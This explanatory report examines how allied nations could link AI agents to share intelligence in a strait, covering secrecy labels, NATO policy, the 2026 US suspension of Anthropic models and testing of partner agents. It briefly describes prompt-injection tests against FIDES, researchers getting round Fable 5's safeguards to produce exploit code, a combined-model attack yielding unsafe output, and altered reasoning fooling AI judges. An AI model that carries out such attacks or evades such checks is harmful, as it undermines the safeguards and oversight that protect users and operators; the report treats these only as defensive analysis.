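A report that combines several items can be read only by those allowed to read every one of them. If each item has a 90% chance of being open to A, independently of the others, A may read 35% of reports that draw on ten items and 4% of those that draw on thirty. The decline would be less steep in practice because restrictions are not independent; a nation that withholds one radar track will probably withhold the rest. But a single C-only item in the orchestrator's memory makes everything it writes afterwards C-only, including a routine summary of the fishing fleet.

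Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it, without using language models, in groups of agents that divided up 20-step tasks. They measured the share of steps that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In groups of five working agents with four sensitive steps per task, routing everything through a central orchestrator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. C's orchestrator occupies the same central position in the strait.

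Adding agents reduced creep, because each agent's separate memory partly contained the spread, but it also added connections to monitor. With a direct link between every pair, five agents need 10 links and 20 need 190. Giving the sensitive steps to a few dedicated agents always worked better than distributing them at random. No arrangement stopped the creep altogether, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, the deliberate loosening of a label.

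### Systems that apply the method to agents

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, the best-documented system. FIDES is built around the planner, the model that plans an agent's next step. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's, FIDES puts the data in a sealed variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. C's orchestrator could then forward "note 3" to A without reading it, and its later reports would stay open to everyone.

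When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, a second model with no tools reads the variable and returns an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. Before any message goes out, an ordinary program can check that every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 simulated office tasks, with attacks that hid instructions in the material. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded. On tasks involving a workplace chat service, an ordinary agent completed 93% without the checks and 20% with them, while FIDES completed 48% with them. On travel tasks, however, FIDES completed only 41%, against the ordinary agent's 73%. These figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a stronger model raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. The tests are only indirect evidence about secrecy, because FIDES sealed data in them for being untrustworthy, not for being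 confidential.

*SPA* (2026) addresses the memory problem with a design for agents that persist from one query to the next. Every value has one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness, and the system checks each plan against these labels before the agent carries it out. If B's Monday track kept its label in storage, a check on Thursday could still stop it.

### Ways to release more

Traditionally, a person solves this by writing a version that more people may read. An old directive from the US Director of Central Intelligence defines the "tear line" as the place on a report where this version begins. The text below the line should keep the substance of the text above it but leave out sensitive sources and methods. For the silent ship, it might give the ship's name and position but omit the radar and the informant. A person can judge whether a detail that is harmless now would later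 identify the informant.

Labels can reduce the number of messages an officer has to judge to those that fail the check. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. On the same set of office tasks, it needed about 19 human interventions, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 76%. They let users vouch for untrusted data in advance but deliberately offered no equivalent for secrets. They argue that the decision to release a secret depends so much on the situation that a person should approve each action separately.

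Rules can produce the reduced version faster. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) have an application offer several versions of a message, from a full explanation to a bare receipt, and choose the least revealing one that still lets the recipient do its job. Each release specifies its recipient, purpose and expiry time, and whether the recipient may forward or store it. In their scheduling example, a coordinator needs one free time slot, not a person's whole calendar. Deleting the word "medical" from the calendar would not be enough, since regular absences could still reveal medical treatment.

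They compared this with a filter that released the same short text without the conditions. Both protected the content equally well at release, but only the conditions then blocked forwarding, storage and retrieval after expiry. The conditions work only where every message passes through the checking program. Nation A cannot count on that inside B's headquarters unless B runs the same program honestly. *Agent libOS* (2026) permits a single release of exact content to an exact recipient, but it likewise does not control what the recipient does after delivery.

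A series of short answers can also reveal a secret. If B's agent will say only whether a submarine is in one half of a given area, A's agent can keep halving the area and asking again. Ten answers are enough to place the submarine in one of 1,024 squares. Xu and colleagues limit this with a budget for the total risk of all releases, but someone has to estimate how much risk each answer adds.

C could instead run a separate agent for each group of readers, and give each agent only the items its whole group may read. The agent for A and C would work from the photograph and the informant's note, and the one for B and C from the photograph and the radar track. An agent for all three nations would have only the photograph. The agents' reports would not need release decisions, as long as the labels were correct and the agents had no shared memory. But A and B would get different reports on the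 same ship and might act on them differently. The number of possible groups also doubles with each new member, although an alliance would need only a few of them.

For the strait, it would probably be best for each owner to prepare the reduced version of its information before sharing it. B's agent could issue every radar track twice, once in full for B and C and once for everyone, with the position rounded to the nearest five kilometres. The orchestrator could then build a common picture from the versions open to everyone and a fuller one for C. B would set the rounding rule in advance and keep control of its own information. However, hiding a report's origin could again lead the orchestrator to count one sighting twice.

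### Leaks that labels do not prevent

Suppose the informant tells C that a ship will unload weapons in Sector 7 at 02:00. B isn't allowed to read this, and C's orchestrator never mentions it to B. At 01:30 C's patrol boat leaves for Sector 7, and B watches it on coastal radar. After this has happened three times, B can conclude that C has a source in the port. Secrecy labels don't prevent this because they apply to messages, and B learned it from the boat's movements.

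Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but that an observer who sees which tools an agent calls, and in what order, can still infer something from its choices. Their model also excludes timing. They considered a stronger guarantee, under which secret data could not influence anything an outsider can observe, and rejected it as too restrictive. Under that guarantee, C's orchestrator would have to ignore the informant whenever it directed a boat that B could see. C could instead hide the connection by also sending boats to Sector 7 on nights when nothing is due, but this would use extra fuel and crew time.

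A refusal can be just as revealing. If the orchestrator answers B's questions about every ship except one, B knows which ship interests C. A standard reply such as "no further information" helps only if the orchestrator also gives it regularly when asked about ships that don't interest C.

Labels also fail when harmless facts become secret in combination, which officials call classification by compilation. If everyone may read three reports, the labels let everyone read the combination too, even if it shows when the strait is unguarded. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) identifies this as a risk of all language models, although its US Army model was trained only on unclassified, publicly released material. Someone would have to write a rule for each dangerous combination, and people tend to recognise those only after seeing them.

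### NATO's position in 2026

NATO has yet to agree on most of the rules that such labels would enforce. In May, Major General Paul Lynch, who directs the alliance's intelligence policy, told an American conference that commercial satellite data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds". Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports that he wants to combine such data with national and partner intelligence across 32 national classification systems. He said the alliance still lacks classification guides and releasability rules, among other things.

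Lynch says AI makes this harder because allies need to know not only who may share what, but also whose model produced a report, what data trained it, and how confident the model must be before a commander can use the result. He described two national models that give a commander contradictory reports, with no agreed basis for choosing between them. Military Times reports that he called for one common AI model across NATO, while Breaking Defense quotes him asking for common model documentation, interfaces and data descriptions. The second version is far easier for allies to accept because each could keep its own agent. Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether NATO sets these standards before the technology outpaces them.

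Admiral Vandier said in November that NATO has the technology but cannot share classified data on a large scale, which suggests that little had changed by then. He also called it a major problem to keep secrets in a commercial cloud, meaning computers that companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google run for their customers. Adevărul reports him as saying that AI might help by masking the sensitive data so that allies send only what an operation needs. This amounts to rule-based release with a model doing the editing. Adevărul's report does not explain how anyone would check the result, and the calendar example shows how a secret can survive in text after every sensitive word has been removed.

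Clouds also need accreditation, a formal decision that a system is safe enough for information at a given secrecy level. In November 2025, Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, described a cloud for the battlefield data that Ukraine wants to share. Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* (2025) reports that the equipment was ready and that Goffus hoped to open the service in January 2026, but that NATO had no policy for accrediting it. NATO's security tools were designed to protect traditional secret networks, where anyone who gets in has already passed the main check, whereas a shared cloud has to check each user against each piece of data.

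NATO has since cleared Maven for its classified network, so accreditation is possible for at least one platform under one authority. NATO's longer-term plan is data-centric security, in which protection stays with the data wherever it moves. AFCEA's *NATO Prioritizes Data-Centricity for Digital Sovereignty, Interoperability* gives 2030 as the target for a fully integrated data-sharing system across the alliance. Labels like those in the strait would fit this plan well, but several of the supporters AFCEA quotes work for technology vendors.

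### Whether to loosen the rules

If the informant reports that the ship carries mines, and B's patrol boat is the nearest vessel, C's rule keeps the warning from the crew who most need it. Speed is another reason to loosen such rules. The Atlantic Council reports that Ukraine's Delta system, which combines satellite, radar and drone data, cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from about 72 hours to two minutes. Delta belongs to Ukraine alone, which does not need an ally's consent to combine its own data.

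Some evidence suggests that originator control itself holds information back. The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018) reproduces an internal US National Security Agency article from April 2006, which reports that an effort to avoid the originator-control marking increased the dissemination of counterterrorism intelligence by 75%. The figure measures how widely reports were shared, and does not show whether anyone made better decisions or whether more secrets leaked.

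The case for keeping the rules is that nobody can take back a leaked secret. If B's headquarters leaks the note, C's informant may die, and others in the port will refuse to talk. Countries are also more willing to share under originator control, because C would probably tell A nothing if A could pass the note to anyone. Agents strengthen the case, since an intruder's agent could search years of released reports for patterns that no human would have time to find.

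Much of the disagreement is about where the information came from, but the crew of B's boat need only the warning. C could authorise its orchestrator in advance to send "stay two miles from this ship" to any vessel in danger, without giving a reason. B might guess that C has a source, and C would have to accept that risk before the operation began. The note itself should stay under C's control, and an officer should decide each time whether to release it.

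## When the supplying nation withdraws access

If Nation B's agent runs on a model that a company hosts in Nation A, A's government can stop the agent without touching B's equipment. In the best-documented case of a government withdrawing a hosted model, the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreigners from two of its models. Published accounts describe the effects on businesses and software defenders, not on any military operation.

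### The June shutdown

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. The company therefore offers the models only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries on 2 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported a day earlier that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would join. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists both ENISA and NATO, but adds that Anthropic has not confirmed the full list.

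Accounts conflict on what ENISA and NATO received. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that both got Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. But Anthropic's announcement concerned an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out only on 9 June. The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised this access three months before. ENISA therefore probably had a much longer wait for Mythos 5, rather than losing it in June. It is unclear what NATO had and whether it lost anything.

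Along with Mythos 5, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards for general use. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Four days later, a member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

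Access returned in stages, which explains why press reports give different dates. On 26 June the government let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still working with the government on 30 June to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad. ENISA's wait suggests that extending access to those partners took far longer than lifting the controls.

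### The security case and the objections

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. If officials believed that foreigners could use the method for attacks, they had reason to act before the technical dispute was settled. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds that reasoning persuasive.

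Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the one method in the report, but officials could not learn from them whether somebody would soon find a worse one. However, Anthropic says government testers judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

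Allied critics object less to the security concern than to how Washington decides. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement under which the US government sees certain new models before anyone else, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to release powerful models in stages, but objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria. By contrast, a published law sets out the European Union's powers to examine models. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that allies were still frustrated in July, and that a US senator planned to attend the summit partly to reassure them.

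### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way, but on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

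Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a US official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that officials wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a serious reason, since The Next Web reports that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours during a government test. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

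LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the reason Britain did not get Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but the request became public about three weeks after the launch, and Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list the others. The announcement therefore does not show that Britain received Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

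### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department issued the June order under its export regulations, through an "is informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and they take effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

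Export law fits this case badly because it is unclear what the company exports. The weights, the most obvious item, stay on the company's servers. A model's answers might count if they contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, but the order named the two models, not particular answers. The remaining possibility is access itself. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export law assumes an item moves from one country to another, whereas here the model stays in place and only its abilities are available abroad.

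Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on "deemed exports", which treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That exclusion weakens one argument Commerce could make, that a foreigner with access can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Commerce also cited a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

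In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, but an ally in the middle of an operation could not wait for a court to rule.

A could more easily regulate a sealed copy in B's headquarters under such a law, because the weights would cross the border.

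### How far this applies to military agents

The events of 2026 concerned commercial services, cyber defence and safety testing, so they are only indirect evidence about linked military agents. Armed forces might be less exposed to a loss of access in some respects. They often have to accredit a system before using it, which favours older versions, and the June order did not apply to older models. Governments may also have agreements with each other that ordinary customers lack.

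Allied forces may be more exposed in another respect. Anthropic had to shut out its American customers too, and Washington wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the US AI industry. A military network identifies each user's nation, so nation A could disconnect B alone and keep its own forces and C running, with much less harm to itself.

Supplying nations have also restricted military support that does not involve hosted models. ECFR recalls that Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow cruise missiles but could not at first let it fire them at targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended its intelligence and military aid to Ukraine. An ally planning for agents should therefore consider both a complete cut-off and a refusal to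 support a particular use.

### Five ways to arrange supply

A country that depends on another's model has several choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | Cost | Performance | If A withdraws access | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the dependence | Lowest | The best A will sell | The agent stops | A's company and government |
| Keep a second supplier | A second contract and second round of tests | Similar or somewhat lower | The agent continues if A does not control both | The suppliers, unless B holds the second model's weights |
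| Hold a sealed copy | Hardware, guards and fees | The same at first, then increasingly out of date | The agent continues until the key expires | Mostly A |
| Build a national model | High, though estimates vary widely | Probably well behind the best | The agent continues if B also controls the computers | B |
| Fund a shared model | High, but divided among members | Possibly better than a national model | The agent continues if A does not host or control it | The members together |

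B can reasonably accept the dependence when the agent only saves time and officers can do its work for a few weeks. B should still read the contract carefully. Anthropic, for example, required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, and B may not want a record of its questions about ships kept in A's country for a month.

A second supplier helps only if the same government cannot stop both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year. If the risks are independent, B has a 0.25% chance of losing both in the same year. If one government controls both, the chance could be close to 5%. This is a realistic concern, since Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

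The second model could be one whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can switch off a copy that B already runs on its own computers. In July the AISI found that two recent models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap would be a small drawback in a reserve model, if it is similar for tracking ships. However, both models are Chinese, and Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the country should not rely on Chinese models.

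Tarassenko argued that the institute could lead the training of a national model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. A model trained on that budget might sort radar reports well without matching the best American systems. RUSI reports that a British industrial group including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", which is a much more ambitious aim. The government is spending £1.6 billion on national AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion on hardware. Its minister in the Lords argued for controlling parts of the supply chain that other countries need, which would give Britain something to bargain with if it lost access. However, bargaining takes time and would not keep agents running in the meantime.

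A national model also needs computers that the nation controls. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign companies run most of the rest through their own management software and could make servers in Britain unusable.

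The Oxford researchers want Britain to develop advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like CERN or Airbus. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a similar partnership of mid-sized economies, which could spread a single training run over data centres in several countries. They acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States, and that nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques for doing this at the scale of the largest models. Each member would also need a copy of the weights, because otherwise the member that hosts the model could cut off the rest.

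### Shared standards and American software

Even an ally with its own model may depend on another country's software to connect it. ECFR cites the Government Reference Architecture, American software that lets drones from different makers work on a common foundation. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. Some of the code also falls under US arms-export rules. ECFR wants every participating government to see the source code of such systems, and an independent multinational body to certify and distribute them. If that isn't possible, it wants Europe, Canada and Ukraine to build their own architecture, though it admits the cost would be high.

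The case for American software is that it already works at a scale no ally except Ukraine has matched. If each ally waited for a national alternative, they might remain unable to exchange data for years. NATO itself is still adopting American infrastructure. Tucker (2026) reports in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* that in September Amazon's AWS became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all members.

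B depends less on A if the standard is a published specification rather than a program. If three allies agree on the fields in a search request, B's engineers can write their own software to produce it, and A cannot withdraw that software. But if B can send the request only through a program that A updates and licenses, B depends on A for the program as well as the model.

### Nation B loses its model

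Suppose A's government orders the company to suspend foreign access at 02:10, while the three nations are watching the strait. B's radar and the program that controls its agent run on B's own computers and keep working, but the program can no longer get answers from the model.

| Function | After 02:10 | What B should have prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in ordinary language | Stop at once | A short fixed form, and officers who have practised filling it in |
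| Tasks from C's orchestrator | Stop at once, some of them half finished | Software outside the model that marks them as failed and alerts both staffs |
| Results of drone searches that B's agent requested | Arrive, but the agent cannot read them | A copy of each result for an officer |
| Identification of ships | Degrades: existing labels remain, but new ships get none | A smaller model on B's own computers |
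| The agent's memory of earlier traffic | Disappears if the company stores it | A regular copy in B's headquarters |
| Radar tracks and ships' position signals | Continue | A direct link to C that does not pass through the model |

The first danger is that C's orchestrator treats B's silence as a sign that nothing is happening. B's control program should therefore send a signal every minute to show that the agent is working, and C should mark B's reports as out of date when the signal stops. Reports lose value quickly. Half an hour after leaving radar coverage at 12 knots, a ship could be anywhere within six nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 113 square nautical miles.

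Officers can take over some of the writing. They will send far fewer reports than the agent did, so B should decide in advance which ships matter most.

The smaller model can do some of this work. C's staff know how far to trust the first agent but may know nothing about its replacement, so B should let them test it before the operation. When the replacement takes over, B should tell them which model is now running and which tasks it will refuse.

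B could also ask A beforehand for an exemption. The US government's partial approval of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from its own order. A and B could agree on a similar list for the operation, along with a minimum notice period. A might still break the agreement in a crisis, so B would need its reserve.

When access returns, B should test the agent again before reconnecting it. Fable 5 came back after more than two weeks with a filter that blocked more harmless requests than before. A similar change to B's model might make it refuse when C's orchestrator requests a description of a suspected minelayer.

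## Testing a partner's agent before relying on it

C's staff did not build B's model, so they can judge it only by its performance, before the operation and again after any interruption. Trust here means reliance that matches measured performance. If A's agent finds nearly all merchant ships in daylight but misses most small wooden boats in rain, the staff should normally accept its report of an empty shipping lane at noon, but send a patrol boat when looking for a wooden boat in rain. Too little trust is also a problem, because a patrol boat rechecking the shipping lane is not available elsewhere. Trust in Nation A is a separate matter, since a loyal ally can have a poor agent.

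### The assurance case

Engineers usually justify reliance on a system with an assurance case, which has three parts: a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence testers observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For A's agent, the claim might be that it gives the wrong name in fewer than 1% of ship identifications in the strait. The evidence might be 300 correct identifications off A's own coast in June. The argument would then have to include reasons to believe those results apply to the strait in December, when there is less light, more fishing traffic and another nation's agent writing the requests.

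Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part of the case for agents. A force can have a clear claim, plenty of evidence and a signed report, and still have no good reason to expect the agent to behave in service as it did in testing. They also separate testing from the decision to use a system. Testers can measure an error rate, but a commander or official has to decide whether it is acceptable. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable for recognising a tanker seen the day before, but far too high for deciding whether a ship is laying mines.

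### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues drew their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and also interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that agents weaken all eight. This table's examples from the strait are invented.

| What testers assume | What could happen in the strait |
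|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can represent many | Two drone movements look alike, but one leaves a minefield unwatched |
| Testers can list the inputs in advance | B's agent consults a port's website that was not part of the test |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | A fourth nation's agent joins |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | The same request leads to a different search each time, because each step affects the next |
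| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | A's agent builds up three months of memory under the same version number |
| The goal stays fixed | An agent assigned to look for smugglers reads a warning and starts looking for mines |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | C's orchestrator has to interpret sentences from B's agent that no tester wrote |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The officer sees only the combined picture, after the drone has left |

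In the coalition scenario, which resembles the strait, connecting another country's system immediately makes the approved list of connected systems out of date, along with the boundary that determined what each nation was answerable for. Engineers may still treat the connection as routine. The partners get a more consistent picture, but they have more difficulty checking the information in it.

In another of their examples, an agent maintains a shared picture from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences and observations without marking which are which, so the relieving officer cannot tell how much of the picture was observed rather than inferred. The software has not changed, so nothing in current practice would prompt a new test.

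The study covers only public documents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Staff at test ranges also have informal know-how that rarely appears in print. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, so they can infer from the nature of agents that existing methods will work less well, but not how much less. An agent with no lasting memory and only two tools might cause testers little trouble. The study leaves the last row of the table largely unassessed.

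### Agreeing the limits of the mission

The documents that Richard and colleagues reviewed do not support a broad claim such as "A's agent is safe for coalition use". Narrower claims are possible, though some depend on methods that are still immature. The three nations should therefore start by agreeing exactly what A's agent will do in the strait, and under what conditions.

Makers of driverless cars already state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for and test it within those limits. A's agent might have similar limits, such as "merchant ships over 50 metres, in daylight, in Sectors 5 to 9". Military limits are harder to set because an enemy can deliberately create conditions outside them. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) refers to "task-based certifications". Under such a scheme, a certificate for finding merchant ships would not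 cover wooden boats.

A second kind of claim covers an agent's steps as well as its answer. If A's agent identifies the right ship but sends the drone through territorial waters to do so, it has failed. Testers therefore need a record of every tool the agent used and every instruction it gave.

The nations can also claim that an ordinary program will block certain actions. It is much easier to show that a program rejects every flight plan outside Sectors 5 to 9 than to show that a language model will never propose one. But a program can enforce only limits that someone can write down precisely, and "Do not alarm the fishing fleet" is too vague.

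### Testing the agent alone

Suppose testers give A's agent 300 independent identification tasks and it gets all of them right. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the testers can claim a failure rate of no more than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer quickly. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

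The calculation works only if the trials are independent. If the 300 pictures show just ten ships, photographed 30 times each on one calm afternoon, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten successes give an upper bound of 26%. An agent that remembers one trial may also handle the next one differently, so testers should restore the same starting memory before each trial. They should then repeat part of the test with the agent's memory full of real traffic, as it will be in service.

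Partners also need to know the margin of error when they compare agents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 is not necessarily better.

An average success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and a partner's agent succeeds in 80% of the runs. It may succeed eight times out of ten in every scenario, or always succeed in 24 scenarios and always fail in the other six. If it always fails in the same six, the staff can identify them and give those tasks to someone else. If the failures are spread across all the scenarios, running a task again might help, but the staff would need a way to tell which result was right. Testers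 should report the success rate for each scenario as well as the overall average.

Language models can grade all these runs cheaply, but Richard and colleagues report that no model judged every type of task well in the first set of agent runs that experts had graded for comparison. In another experiment they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the rate of wrongly favourable verdicts by up to 90%. They recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify an agent. C's testers could let a model pick out the suspicious runs, but people should grade a random sample of the rest.

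### Testing the agents together

Testing agents separately can miss serious safety problems that appear when they are combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. One possible reason is that each model receives only part of a job, and that part looks harmless. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker and no orchestrator, so the 43% is not an estimate for allied agents.

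The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose A's agent reports positions to within 500 metres and B's agent attaches each report to the nearest radar track. Both agents work as specified and pass their tests. But in a busy lane where ships are only 400 metres apart, B's agent can attach a tanker's name to the ferry beside it. Testing either agent again on its own would not reveal the problem.

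If each of three steps in a search fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

Even if the failures are not independent, the chance that the chain fails cannot exceed 3%, the sum of the three rates. A bigger concern is that each step may fail more than 1% of the time once the agents work together. Testers measured that rate with requests they had written themselves, but in real use, B's agent may have to interpret a vague sentence from another agent. The staff can avoid this problem by testing the whole chain. If 300 independent searches all succeed from request to final report, the upper bound of 1% applies to the whole chain.

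Testing every possible combination quickly becomes impossible. If each of NATO's 32 members brought one agent, there would be 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three:

32 × 31 / 2 = 496

32 × 31 × 30 / 6 = 4,960

If each combination needs 300 ten-minute trials, one test site working day and night would take almost three years to test the pairs and about 28 years to test the groups of three. An agent may also behave differently when it sends a request than when it receives one, and testing both directions doubles the number of pairs to 992.

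Engineers often reduce the number of tests by choosing a small set that covers every combination of two or three settings. This method assumes that most faults involve only a few settings at once, which Richard and colleagues say nobody has confirmed for agents. Limiting the connections between agents is safer. The three agents in the strait form only three pairs and one group of three, and testers can cover all four combinations as long as other agents cannot join without permission.

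Testing of the whole system should include deliberate mistakes at the hand-offs. Testers could capture a correct report from B's agent and change one thing before it reaches C's orchestrator. They might swap latitude and longitude, delete "probably", give an old sighting the current time or replace one ship's name with another's. They would record which agent noticed the mistake, and how far it travelled if none did. Richard and colleagues suggest checking the set of mistakes against a published list of 14 ways groups of agents fail, and replaying failures from earlier trials.

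The results need to show each kind of mistake separately. Suppose C's orchestrator catches all 50 reports with an impossible position but only 10 of 50 with a plausible wrong name. Its overall score is 60%, but a simple automated check could also have caught the 50 impossible positions. It missed 80% of the wrong names, which are the more dangerous mistakes.

### The same model on different computers

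Even if allies ran the same model to reduce this work by sharing test results, each would still need some tests of its own, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. In a September 2025 experiment described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 copies of a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical until they named his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

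Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but the answers drifted further apart because each word affects the ones that follow. A tester who asked only once would have had a 99.2% chance of missing the rarer wording, and one who asked 300 times would still have had about a 9% chance of missing it.

The differences arise because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

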